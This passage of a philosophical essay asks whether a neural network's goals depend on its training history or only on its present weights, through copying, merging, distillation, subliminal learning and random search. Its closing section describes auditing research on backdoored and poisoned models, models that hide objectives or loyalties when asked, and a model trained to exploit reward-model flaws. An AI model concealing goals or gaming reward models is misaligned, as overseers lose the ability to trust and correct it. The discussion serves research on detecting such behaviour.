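The same experiment can separate what the mouse wants from what is only a means to it. The mouse responds to changes in the ice, so it might care which square it ends up on. To check, the experimenters arrange for the mouse to get cheese equally often wherever it goes. If it then stops responding to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm and prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals.

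The algorithm's answer depends on which variables the researchers include. If they left the cheese out of their model, the algorithm would label the mouse's position as its goal, because position would be the last thing in the model that the mouse's choice affects. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the choice of variables. Similarly, researchers studying the coin agents couldn't discover that an agent wanted the coin if they left the coin out of their model.

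### Where the system ends

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning. A frozen network generally won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, but retraining would produce a network that did.

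Whether the test distinguishes the two networks in the coin pair can depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system includes only the weights, neither network adapts to a new position of the coin, so the test shows no difference between them. If it also includes the training programs, we can consider what would have happened if the coin had been halfway along every level from the start. A's training would probably have produced a network that went for the coin, while B's would still have produced one that ran to the end. Because only the wider system around A responds to where the coin is, the coin is a goal of that system and not of the one around B.

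This agrees with the historical view, and it counts a difference that seemed too thin before, namely what each program would have done on levels that never came up. But it doesn't show that identical networks have different goals. The two training programs contain different reward rules, so the wider systems aren't identical. Someone who holds the current-structure view can accept that two different systems have different goals. This would be a problem for her view only if the wider system's goal also belonged to the weights alone, and Kenton and colleagues don't claim that. On their account the agent is the training process, and the frozen network alone usually isn't an agent.

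An unselected twin of either network fails the test even when the boundary includes its creation process. If a random number generator produced the twin's weights, it would have produced the same ones wherever the coin was. The trained network passes with the wider boundary. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, and this seems right for an agent like the one in CoinRun.

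### Agents that adapt with frozen weights

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss language models, but they explain that people pass their test easily because you can just tell a person that her actions now have different consequences. You can tell a chatbot too. If you describe the mouse's situation to a current chatbot and ask it to get the cheese, it can work out that it should go right. If you add that the cheese is now on the right with probability 0.1, it can work out that it should go left, without any change to its weights.

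If learning from text counts as adaptation, a language model acting as an agent can pass the test without help from its creation process. A critic might object that the chatbot isn't really adapting, because its weights are a fixed rule and the message about the cheese is just one more input. The coin agent also responds to inputs by a fixed rule when it jumps over an obstacle, and that rule would stay the same if jumping stopped working. But the same objection would disqualify the mouse, because its repeated trials are also inputs, which at some level a fixed mechanism turns into new behaviour. We let the mouse learn about the change through its eyes and nose, so we should let the chatbot learn about it through text.

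An unselected twin of that language model would also pass, since it would give the same answers. A capable language model can therefore count as an agent without the history that a thermostat needs. This argument for including a system's past is weaker for systems that adapt better while they run.

However, much of what the test finds in a language model will come from its instructions. If told to avoid the cheese, the chatbot will adapt its behavior to stay away from it. In the language agents that *AI Wellbeing* considers, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the agent's memory file that begins "You desire that", so someone could remove the desire by deleting the sentence. The best candidate for a belief is another sentence in the same file. "Present structure" must therefore include the memory as well as the weights, and two agents with the same weights but different files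 can have different goals regardless of their histories.

To find goals that the weights contribute, researchers would have to keep the instructions the same and separate outcomes that normally go together. For example, an agent might answer customers' questions and receive a rating after each answer. Accurate answers usually get better ratings, so the agent could be pursuing either accuracy or high ratings. The researchers could tell it that the ratings now come from a random number generator, and then change some facts about the products. If it still looks up the new facts, ratings weren't its only goal, but if it stops, they probably were.

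Such tests would be best run on systems that act as well as talk. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that for a model confined to conversation, there is no clear line between acting and communicating. If such a model contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which assertion shows what it believes. If a software agent says it will check the facts and then doesn't open the file, its actions are better evidence than its statement.

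### Mistakes without a past

The hardest objection to the current-structure view is that present structure may not determine which behaviors are mistakes. Suppose that an agent reaches the end of 970 levels out of 1,000 and falls into a gap on the other 30. If its goal depends only on its dispositions, a defender of the view must explain why its goal isn't to reach the end on those 970 levels and fall into a gap on those 30, since the agent achieved that goal perfectly. On the historical view, the falls are failures because training rewarded only reaching the end. Without appealing to training, it is unclear what makes them failures. A commenter on Demski's post would welcome a theory of function without history, but says it has proved difficult to find anything in structure alone that grounds what a thing is *supposed* to do.

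An interpretationist can answer part of this. The odd goal doesn't predict whether the agent will fall on level 1,001, while "It wants to reach the end and occasionally slips" predicts success about 97% of the time. A goal is supposed to be part of the best explanation, and a list of past results doesn't explain anything, so the interpretationist attributes the simple goal to the agent and counts the 30 falls as slips.

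That works when the falls are scattered at random. But suppose the agent falls on every level with a dark background and on no others. "It wants to reach the end, except on dark levels, where it wants to fall" then predicts its behaviour perfectly. We would much rather say that it can't see the gaps in the dark, but to justify this, we need a way to distinguish a failure from an unusual goal.

Biehl and Virgo's framework allows for this kind of failure because it requires a machine's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct. The machine may reason flawlessly from a false model of its surroundings and end up doing the wrong thing. If we interpret the beeping device as wanting cheese and put it somewhere the beeps usually come from the wrong side, it will keep moving away from the cheese, and this will be a mistake regardless of any history of selection. Similarly, the agent on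 the dark levels could be treating the gaps as solid ground.

But the device can also be interpreted as hating cheese, in which case it is doing well in its new surroundings and was making mistakes in the old ones. So the framework explains mistakes without appealing to history, but only once we have settled on an interpretation. Ryder's substitute content has a similar weakness, since it too depends on what we find it useful to attribute.

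Kenton and colleagues' causal test can narrow the choice. Combining the two ideas gives a standard that doesn't depend on the system's history. An output is a mistake if the system would have acted differently if it had information about what the output would lead to. Suppose the agent can learn during a game, falls into one dark gap and jumps over the next. The first fall was a mistake, because the agent changed course once it had the information. If it keeps walking into gaps it can plainly detect, and even takes detours to reach them, we should start to take the unusual goal seriously.

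The standard also applies to the earlier case in which Poland's capital moves, say to Kraków, and both networks still answer "Warsaw". On the historical view, only the network that had human feedback is mistaken. Researchers who ignore the history could start by giving each network a news report about the move. Both would presumably switch to "Kraków", but this isn't enough to show that they aim at the truth, because "Kraków" is also the most likely continuation of a text that announces the move. The researchers need texts in which the likely answer and the true answer differ, such as a quiz half filled in by a confused student. If the networks correct the student's errors, they are better interpreted as aiming at the truth, and "Warsaw" was a mistake for both. If they carry on in the student's style, they are better interpreted as aiming at likely text, and "Warsaw" was a mistake for neither.

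The condition "had it known" is difficult to test. A chatbot might switch to "Kraków" merely to agree with the user, so the researchers should also try a claim that no informed person would believe, such as a move to Lima, and see whether the chatbot switches just as readily. They must supply information rather than instructions, because a clever enough instruction can get a chatbot to do almost anything. They also have to decide which ways of supplying the information are fair, since a network won't correct itself after reading a report in a language it can't process. This difficulty is related to Hundertmark's problem about normal conditions, but it is less serious here because the researchers can convey the same fact in many ways and see whether the responses converge on one outcome.

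Some systems can't use information about their effects at all, so by this standard they never make mistakes of their own. A thermostat is one example, and a frozen coin agent that runs past the coin is another. They can only fail to do what their users want. This is easy to accept for machines that people made for a purpose. It is harder to accept for a heart that has never pumped, because this standard can't count the heart as defective, as the historical view does.

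A historical theorist would say that the model in the earlier case, ruined by noise in its weights, still has its old goals and is failing to achieve them. On the current-structure view, the noise destroyed the model's goals along with its abilities, so it has no goals left to fail at.

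## Does a copied, merged, distilled or randomly found network share its twin's goals?

Engineers make new networks from old ones by copying, merging and distilling them, and researchers have found working networks by drawing weights at random. Only copying reliably produces identical weights. But if any of these methods did produce a network with exactly the same weights as A, the agent that was rewarded for touching the coin, then on the current-structure view the new network would have A's goals, however it was made. On the historical view, each method has to be considered separately, because each gives the weights a different past.

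### Copying

To copy a weight file, a computer reads each number and writes the same number somewhere else. It can then compute a hash of each file and copy the file again if the hashes don't match. The copy therefore depends on the original. If A's first weight had been 0.7 instead of 0.3, the copy's first weight would be 0.7 too.

For a historical theorist, this dependence matters more than the resemblance. According to Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, a thing has the function of doing F, roughly speaking, if it meets either of these conditions:

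- it is a reproduction (for example a copy, or a copy of a copy) of earlier things that actually did F, and it exists because they did
- its producer has the function of doing F, and normally does F by making things like it.

She calls a function that comes from a producer "derived".

A fresh copy of A meets the condition about reproduction. A touched the coin many times during training, which is partly why its weights have their present values, and the copy reproduces those weights. So the copy has the function of touching the coin before anyone has run it. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, treats reproduction as the central insight of Millikan's approach, though he adds that not everyone accepts that functions are historical. Papineau (2002) cites printed versions of Magna Carta, which are all alike because they descend by copying from the same original. Proof-readers help keep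 them alike by catching unfaithful copies, as hash checks do for weights.

In the passage that Millikan quotes from Davidson, Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence, so he isn't a copy in this sense. If Davidson had been taller, the lightning would still have made a replica of the shorter man. But if a machine scanned Davidson and built a duplicate, the duplicate's heart would depend on his, so on Millikan's definition that heart would be for pumping blood. Copying a network is therefore much more like scanning Davidson than like the lightning strike.

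The view that training history determines a network's goals can have odd consequences when A and B are copied. Suppose an engineer copies each network onto an unlabelled disk and then forgets which is which. If A and B have different goals, so do the copies, but she couldn't work out from the disks which copy has the goal of touching the coin.

Many storage systems make this worse by storing identical files only once. Suppose someone uploads A and then B. The system detects that the files are identical, discards B's upload and makes both names point to the data from A. A user who asks for B now gets numbers that came physically from A. But she would have received different numbers if B's weights had been different, and the same numbers if A's had been, because the system would then have stored B separately. Her network descends from A if we follow the physical route, and from B if we follow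 the dependence. A historical theorist has to decide which of these makes something a copy.

A line of copies can also gain functions that the original never had. Suppose a video of A running past the coin makes people laugh, and thousands of them copy A for that reason. The later copies exist because earlier ones ran past the coin, so on Millikan's definition, running past the coin becomes one of their functions. If they also keep A's old function, they will fail at at least one of the two whenever they meet a coin halfway along a level. A theorist who counts only recent selection would say that the old function has lapsed, as flight has for penguins' wings. On the current-structure view, the copies still have the same goals because their weights haven't changed.

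### Merging

The simplest way to merge two networks is to average them, weight by weight. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) uses this method, among others, to combine a medical language model with a general assistant. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the parents' weights, the merged weights are

*θ* = *αθ*₁ + (1 − *α*)*θ*₂,

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of each parent. With weights of 1 and 3 and *α* at ½, the result is 2.

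Suppose two one-weight models learned the lines *y* = *x* and *y* = 3*x*, so their weights are 1 and 3. Averaging them gives a merged model with *w* = 2, the same weight as a model trained on (1, 2) and (2, 4). For an input of 2, the trainers of the two original models wanted outputs of 2 and 6, but the merged model returns 4. Its trained twin also returns 4, and has the function of doing so.

On the historical view, the offspring doesn't seem to have that function, because no training favoured a weight of 2. If it inherited its parents' functions instead, it would be supposed to return both 2 and 6, and it would fail at both. It also isn't clearly a reproduction of either parent. Its weight depends on theirs, since raising the first parent's weight to 1.2 would raise the offspring's to 2.1, but it matches neither. A child normally gets each copy of a gene from one parent, so that copy can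 be a reproduction of the parent's, whereas averaging blends both parents' weights into a new value.

Not every merging method averages in this way. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes TIES, a method that keeps the dominant direction of change for each weight when the parents' changes conflict. There is a stronger case that a weight merged this way descends from the parents that changed it in that direction.

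The two networks in the coin pair, A and B, have identical weights, so any weighted average of them has those weights too. Let *α* be A's share of the average. At *α* = 1 the result is a copy of A and has the function of touching the coin, while at *α* = 0 it is a copy of B and doesn't. As *α* falls from 1 to 0, the function must disappear at some point or fade gradually, even though the weights never change. A historical theorist could say that one contributing parent is enough to pass on a function, but then a network with 0.001% of its ancestry from A has the coin as a goal and a pure copy of B doesn't.

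### Do traits survive a merge?

Merging two networks by averaging their weights usually works only if they have a common ancestor. For example, a small network can compute the absolute value of a number using two units, each of which outputs zero if it receives a negative number and otherwise passes the number on. One unit receives the input multiplied by 1, the other receives it multiplied by −1, and the network adds their outputs. A second network with the same units in the opposite order has weights (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1), but always gives the same outputs. Averaging the two networks makes both weights 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input. Merging two networks that pursue the same goal equally well could therefore produce a network that doesn't pursue it at all.

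Engineers avoid this by merging models fine-tuned (trained further on a specialised task) from the same base model, because their units usually stay in corresponding places. The merged model also keeps much of the base model's structure, so a historical theorist can say that it inherits the base model's functions, much as a copy would. This doesn't settle whether it also inherits the functions of traits that only one parent has.

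Those traits often survive in a weaker form. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned a Llama model on conversations that showed a high or low level of one personality trait, such as agreeableness. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones and added multiples of the difference back to the original. Another model interviewed the result and scored its answers from 1 to 5. For a single trait, the correlation between the multiplier and the score was above 0.9, and changing the multiplier could move the agreeableness score from 1.1 to 4.9. When they merged all five traits at once, the average correlation was between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on the method. In short texts the models wrote about themselves, the average correlation was at most 0.30. These tests measured how the models talked rather than what they did, so they are only weak evidence about goals.

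*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges instruction-tuned models back into their base models. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test for toxic text fell and settled near the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. This makes sense if the base model already had the hazardous knowledge. Both models would then have it, whereas only the instruction-tuned model had learned to avoid toxic text.

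A trait's strength in a merged network needn't be proportional to the share of the parent it came from. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) averages a model's released weights with those of a fine-tuned version in varying proportions. The released model's accuracy was 72.9% and the fine-tuned model's was 92.6%, and the halfway model was 6.9 points above the average of the two. Half of the change in the weights therefore gave about 85% of the improvement.

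Larger merges are less reliable. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged 25 groups of eight specialist models. In two-thirds of the groups, performance on the worst task fell by more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models on every task. In a separate experiment, averaging eight specialists reduced accuracy on one yes-or-no language task from 78.9% to 19.7%, much worse than guessing. Conflicts between the specialists' internal representations predicted these failures much better than conflicts between their weights, which had little predictive value.

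*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) reports that a merged model's performance typically falls between its parents'. On the current-structure view, this is evidence about which goals the merged model has, since its weights differ from both parents'. Someone who holds the historical view can accept the same finding and still ask whether a trait that survived a merge is *for* anything.

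### Keeping a merge because it works

Engineers rarely merge two models without testing the result, and they usually try several blends. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes merging a language model with a version of it adapted to Wolof, a West African language. The developers tried a range of blends and chose 0.4 of the base model and 0.6 of the adapted one. *Darwin Family* (2026) presents an evolutionary merging method and criticises fixed-share blending for relying on the assumption that all weights merge equally well.

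We can do the same with the one-weight parents. Suppose a tester wants the line *y* = 2*x* and tries five blends on the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4):

| *α* | Merged weight | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

She keeps the blend with *w* = 2 and deletes the rest. This model now still exists because it gets *y* = 2*x* right.

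Whether that gives the model a function depends on what counts as selection. In natural selection, successful organisms leave more descendants. Garson's looser notion requires only that some things last when others don't, so selection could also happen among parts of a brain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. By that standard, the tester selected the merged model for fitting *y* = 2*x*, and it now has the same function as its trained twin.

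The test didn't change any weights, so Søgaard could object again that a process that leaves a model unchanged can't change what the model means or aims at. But the historical theorist has a better answer this time. Feedback that neither changes nor removes anything doesn't select, but the tester deleted four other models, and so selected among models rather than among values of a weight in a single model.

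The function a merge gets in this way comes from the test used to select it rather than from its parents. If the parents aimed at truth and a company keeps the merge that customers rate most highly, the merged model has the function of pleasing customers. It may also have inherited the parents' function from a common ancestor, in which case the two functions can conflict.

### Distillation

In distillation, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. The student can learn from the teacher's finished answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Either way, the training program measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's, not whether the teacher was right.

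A distilled student with only one weight can end up with exactly its teacher's weight. If the teacher has *w* = 2, it returns 2 for an input of 1, and a student with a learning rate of 1 reaches 2 in one update. But a large student's weights normally differ from its teacher's, so the two networks are identical only if we stipulate that their weights happen to match.

Suppose we distil A into a student that ends up with the same weights. The training program rewarded A for touching the coin, but it rewarded the student for making the same moves as A. If the coin lies halfway along a level, both networks run past it. On the historical view, A has failed, but the student seems to have succeeded, since it did exactly what A would do. More generally, a perfect student that repeats its teacher's mistakes is doing what it was trained to do.

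But people also learn by imitation, and we don't usually describe the results like this. A child who learns to tie her shoelaces by copying her father may care only about doing what he does, but the knot is for keeping her shoes on. If it comes undone, it has failed, even if his always come undone too. Millikan intended her definition to cover customs and learned behaviour as well as organs. The child's movements reproduce movements that kept other people's shoes on, which is why people keep teaching them. By the same reasoning, the student's jumps reproduce A's, which got A across gaps and so to the coin.

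So a historical theorist can say the student has the goal of matching its teacher, the teacher's own goal, or both. If she accepts both, a student that runs past the coin succeeds at matching its teacher but fails at the teacher's goal. The current-structure view is simpler for the stipulated pair, because on that view identical weights mean identical goals. An ordinary student's weights differ from its teacher's, so researchers would have to examine the student itself to find its goals.

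### Preferences that travel through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it with openly available models:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves an animal, such as cats.
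2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Cloud and colleagues found a reliable effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen they found it for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals, using students fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to add to them. Before training, one Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named the wolf in 20.8% of its answers with the amount of adjustment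 that Cloud and colleagues had used, and in 50.4% with four times as much. They found no effect for dolphins with any amount of adjustment.

A list of numbers can pass a love of wolves from teacher to student partly because the two start as the same network. In a simple network, a single adjustable weight *w* could affect two outputs, a "numbers" output equal to *w* and a "wolf" output equal to 5*w*. The teacher and student both start at *w* = 1. Someone raises the teacher's wolf output from 5 to 6 by changing *w* to 1.2, which also moves its numbers output to 1.2. If the student then learns to match only the teacher's numbers output, its weight moves to 1.2 and its wolf output rises to 6.

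A student with different fixed connections might have a wolf output of −5*w*. Matching the same numbers would then lower its wolf output from −5 to −6. The number 1.2 is connected to wolves only through a particular network's wiring.

Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts with its teacher's original weights and learns from the teacher's outputs moves in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. They also showed the effect in a small image classifier when teacher and student shared starting weights, but found no transfer between language models with independent starting weights.

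In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether accidental wiring also explains subliminal learning in language models. They added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights. If the link between animals and numbers consisted of learned associations, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the noise made the shift in the student's preference 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model.

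Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of its new preference disappeared. When they shifted the activity of a different model, OLMo, along its own direction for the same trait, it became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

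Later experiments show that a shared start helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, in the order of their training data, or in both. They counted a student as a success if its probability of naming the animal was higher than that of every control student, and then measured the rise among the successes:

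| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The rises in the last row are mostly tiny, although one student gained 61.1 points. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its finished lists, pairs with the same starting model no longer had a consistent advantage. But a teacher's probabilities can reveal its favourite animal even when the text doesn't mention animals. In one version of the experiment, with a larger student, almost none of the preference transferred once Tang and colleagues had removed the animal names from the comparison.

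Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA. They also saw no effect in Llama 3.1, where Hadley and Gultepe saw a very strong one. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, using plain updates with a high learning rate.

### Has the student gained a goal?

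A student that says its favourite animal is the wolf has gained a disposition to say so, which isn't necessarily a goal. The wolf preference in Nief and colleagues' Qwen students depended heavily on the wording of the conversation. One student was trained with an opening instruction that told it it was Qwen. With the same instruction, it named the wolf 50.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% when the instruction called it ChatGPT and 12.9% when there was no instruction. A lasting goal shouldn't vary this much with the name in the opening instruction.

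*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises another doubt, which is that students in earlier preference studies might have picked up the concept of an animal without the liking, because the teacher always liked the animal. A teacher that hates owls would help to test this. If its student also began to name owls as its favourite, only the concept would have transferred. The transfer can also be imprecise. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences for things similar to those the teacher liked, and Nief and colleagues' wolf students often chose the wolverine.

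Suppose, though, that a student did gain a robust preference, and its weights exactly matched those of a network trained directly by rewarding praise of owls. On the current-structure view, both networks like owls equally. On the historical view, only the directly trained network has the function of praising owls. The student's training favoured weights that predicted the teacher's numbers, and praising owls was a side effect, as the thumping sound is a side effect of the heart pumping blood.

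Millikan's condition about reproduction complicates this verdict. The student's preference depends on the teacher's as a copy depends on an original, since the student would have preferred wolves if the teacher had. But a reproduction inherits a function only if its predecessors had already done something that explains why it exists. In the usual experiment, the teacher's preference for owls comes from an instruction that somebody typed a moment earlier, and it has never done anything. If a company had kept the teacher for years because customers enjoyed hearing about owls, the student could inherit the function of entertaining them, even though it had trained only on numbers.

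### A blind draw and a search

An unselected twin gets its weights from a random draw that nobody tests before keeping. A search also draws weights at random, but it tests each set and discards the failures. The simplest search, guess-and-check, draws complete sets of weights until it finds one with which the network gets every training example right.

A search can produce a real identical pair in the earlier network with ten weights of +1 or −1. Suppose eight of its 1,024 possible settings classify all the training examples correctly, and ordinary training has found one of them. Guess-and-check will take 128 draws on average to find one of the eight, with a one in eight chance that it is the same setting. A laptop could run this search in well under a second.

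An exact match is as unlikely as before for networks of any useful size, but a search may still find a network that works. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues reported that, on small image tasks, networks found by guess-and-check did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of following the slope of the loss. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) describes the evidence since then as conflicting. Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein, for example, found that guess-and-check did worse, especially in wide networks. The 2025 paper proves that, for a simplified kind of network, guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

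Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study an idealised search that picks at random from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Suppose a small network with *d* layers of *w* units could explain the data, and the search uses a larger network with *D* layers of *W* units. With *n* training examples, the chance of an error on a new example is then at most about

*wdWD* / *n*,

leaving out some slowly growing factors. Twice as many examples roughly halve this limit. The reason is that there are an enormous number of ways to build the small network into the large one, since the spare units can take many different weights without affecting the result. Settings that follow the simple rule therefore far outnumber settings that fit the training examples by luck. The result applies to new examples from the same source as the old ones, so it wouldn't tell us what a randomly found coin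 agent would do if someone moved the coin. Madhow and Wang also say that nobody could carry out this search in practice.

More practical methods search part by part. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a method that gives each connection in a network a fixed set of random values and chooses one of them. The program adjusts only the scores that determine which value each connection uses. With eight values per connection, a six-layer network classified small photographs more accurately than the same network trained in the ordinary way.

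All these searches generate candidates at random and keep the ones that pass a test. In one respect this is closer to natural selection than ordinary training is, because the variation is random and each successful combination works before anyone keeps it. If retention is enough for selection, as Garson thinks, a network that survives the search has the function of doing whatever the test required. If its twin's training used the same test, the two networks have the same function.

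If selection requires reproduction, the network that wins the search has no selected function, because it isn't a copy of anything. But the search program is a tool whose function is to find networks that pass the test, so by Millikan's other condition the network can derive a function from it. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson concedes derived functions might cover new traits of this sort. Garson drops the reproduction requirement mainly because it seems arbitrary. So the network may have a function on both theories, but for different reasons. Once people start copying the file because it works, the copies have selected functions on both theories.

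The looser rule risks including too much. On a beach, hard stones outlast soft ones because they are hard, but nobody thinks their hardness has a function. A defender of retention needs a further condition that excludes stones and includes networks. They could require that the candidates compete. A search that keeps the best of 5,000 networks would meet this requirement, but guess-and-check might not, since it judges each candidate alone and stops at the first success.

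None of this gives the unselected twin the function of touching coins. A random number generator is also a tool, so perhaps the twin derives a function from it, but at most the function of being an unpredictable string of numbers.

Nobody in the story searches for the twin, and it would exist whether or not it worked. Nearly every random file is useless, and we picked a useful one when we made up the example, just as Davidson picked a replica with a working brain. That choice may be a hidden search, but it doesn't cause the file to exist or to last.

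### Verdicts by origin

In this table, the question is whether the new network has the same goals as a trained network with exactly the same weights.

| Origin | How the weights could match | Historical view | Current-structure view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Routinely | Yes, at first | Yes |
| Merging, without a test | In toy models or from identical parents | Usually no, unless it inherits the function from a parent | Yes |
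| Merging, kept after a test | In toy models or from identical parents | Yes, if retention is enough and the test matched the twin's training | Yes |
| Distillation | In toy models, otherwise by stipulation | Disputed, because the student learned to match outputs | Yes |
| Random search | In tiny networks | Yes, if retention is enough or the function is derived, and the test matched the twin's training | Yes |
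| Blind draw | In tiny networks, otherwise by stipulation | No, it has no goals at first | Yes |

The verdicts in the last column are firm because they follow from the definition of the current-structure view, as long as the networks also have the same memory and instructions. On the historical view, the verdicts on copying and the blind draw are nearly as firm, because a copy comes from a network with the right past and a blind draw doesn't. The historical verdicts on merging, distillation and search depend on whether selection needs reproduction and whether imitation passes on functions, and historical theorists haven't agreed on either question.

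## Once the weights are fixed, what can training history still tell us?

A fact about the past can help make a claim true, or it can be evidence that the claim is true. A doctor asks a feverish patient about recent travel because a trip to certain countries makes malaria more likely. But the illness is malaria because of the parasites in the patient's blood, and once a blood test has found them, the trip no longer matters to the diagnosis. Sunburn is different, because a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, whatever a test of the skin shows.

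On the historical view, what a network's training selected for is part of what makes something its goal. On the current-structure view, training records are only evidence of what the network's goals are. People who hold either view can use the records as evidence, so the records' usefulness to researchers doesn't show that goals are historical.

### What the weights screen off

The blood test screens off the trip. One fact screens off another when, once we know the first, the second adds nothing to the prediction. A network's weights screen off its training history in this sense:

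P(output | weights, input, history) = P(output | weights, input).

The left side is the probability of an output given the weights, the input and the whole training history, and the right side leaves out the history. The two sides are equal because training history can affect an output only by affecting the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* writes the output as a function of the input and the weights, and describes training as a separate function that turns starting weights into final ones. The data, the order of the batches and any random choices enter only the training function, so they add no information about the output once the weights are known.

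"Input" has to include everything the network receives, such as hidden instructions and stored memories. A company might give its own model different instructions from those it gives a model it downloaded. The models' origins would then affect their answers, but only through the input.

This equation raises an objection to the historical view, that goals should not depend on history if history never changes an output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar argument, that science should classify things by what they can cause, which would put Davidson's kidneys and Swampman's in the same kind. It replies that classifying by actual powers would also exclude many real kidneys from the kind, such as those of people on dialysis.

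The equation is also only about outputs. A historical theorist can accept it and reject a different one:

P(goal | weights, history) = P(goal | weights).

On her view, someone who knows every weight in the coin pair still has to find out what caused each network's rewards. On the current-structure view, the second equation is true, but only for someone who can work out everything that follows from the weights, which nobody can do for a large network.

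### A push left over from training

The first equation describes a network in use. As the earlier pair with *w* at 1.8 showed, stored momentum can separate two networks with identical weights once training resumes. Suppose the program follows these rules:

new momentum = 0.9 × old momentum + slope

new weight = old weight − 0.1 × new momentum.

Suppose two networks each have a single weight, *w* = 2, and the next example gives both a slope of zero. The first has a stored momentum of 1, so its new momentum is 0.9 and its weight moves to 2 − 0.09 = 1.91, while the second has a stored momentum of 0 and its weight stays at 2. If the slope stayed at zero, the first weight would keep drifting towards 1.1 in smaller and smaller steps.

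Learning about the past would therefore improve the prediction of someone who knew only the two weights, but not of someone who also knew the momentum. A stored momentum of 1 might come from a single slope of 1 at the last update, or from a very long run of slopes of 0.1, since 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1. The next weight is 1.91 in both cases. Once the weights and momentum are known, the rest of the past adds no information about the next update, as long as the program stores nothing else that affects it.

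If a company publishes the weights and deletes the momentum, the difference between the two networks disappears. Anyone who trains the two published networks further will start both from the same momentum, usually zero.

### Why auditors still want the records

A network's architecture and weights determine what it would do with every possible input, but people can test only some of those inputs. They could also try to read the weights directly. According to *Computation, not weight access* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has done this for small networks using only the raw weights, but its edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated evaluation.

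*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a harder test. AI models received the weights of two small language models as plain text and, without running any code, had to find the one that someone had poisoned, meaning trained to misbehave. When the poisoning happened during the main training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs. When it happened during a little extra training afterwards, Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and concluded that the training had taught the model to stop early. Overall, leading AI models could often tell which network was suspicious but not what it did.

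Running the network has limits too. Some networks have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Weight Oracles* (2026) points out that someone who doesn't know the trigger can't easily detect a backdoor from the network's outputs or internal activity, and explores training a language model to read another network's weights instead. Asking the network is no more reliable. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 language models that have hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, and don't admit to them when asked directly.

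Training data can make an auditor's job much easier. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model the goal of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. A reward model is the network that stands in for human judges during training on human feedback. The researchers first trained the language model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as rating any recipe higher if it includes chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws, and it began to exploit the other five as well.

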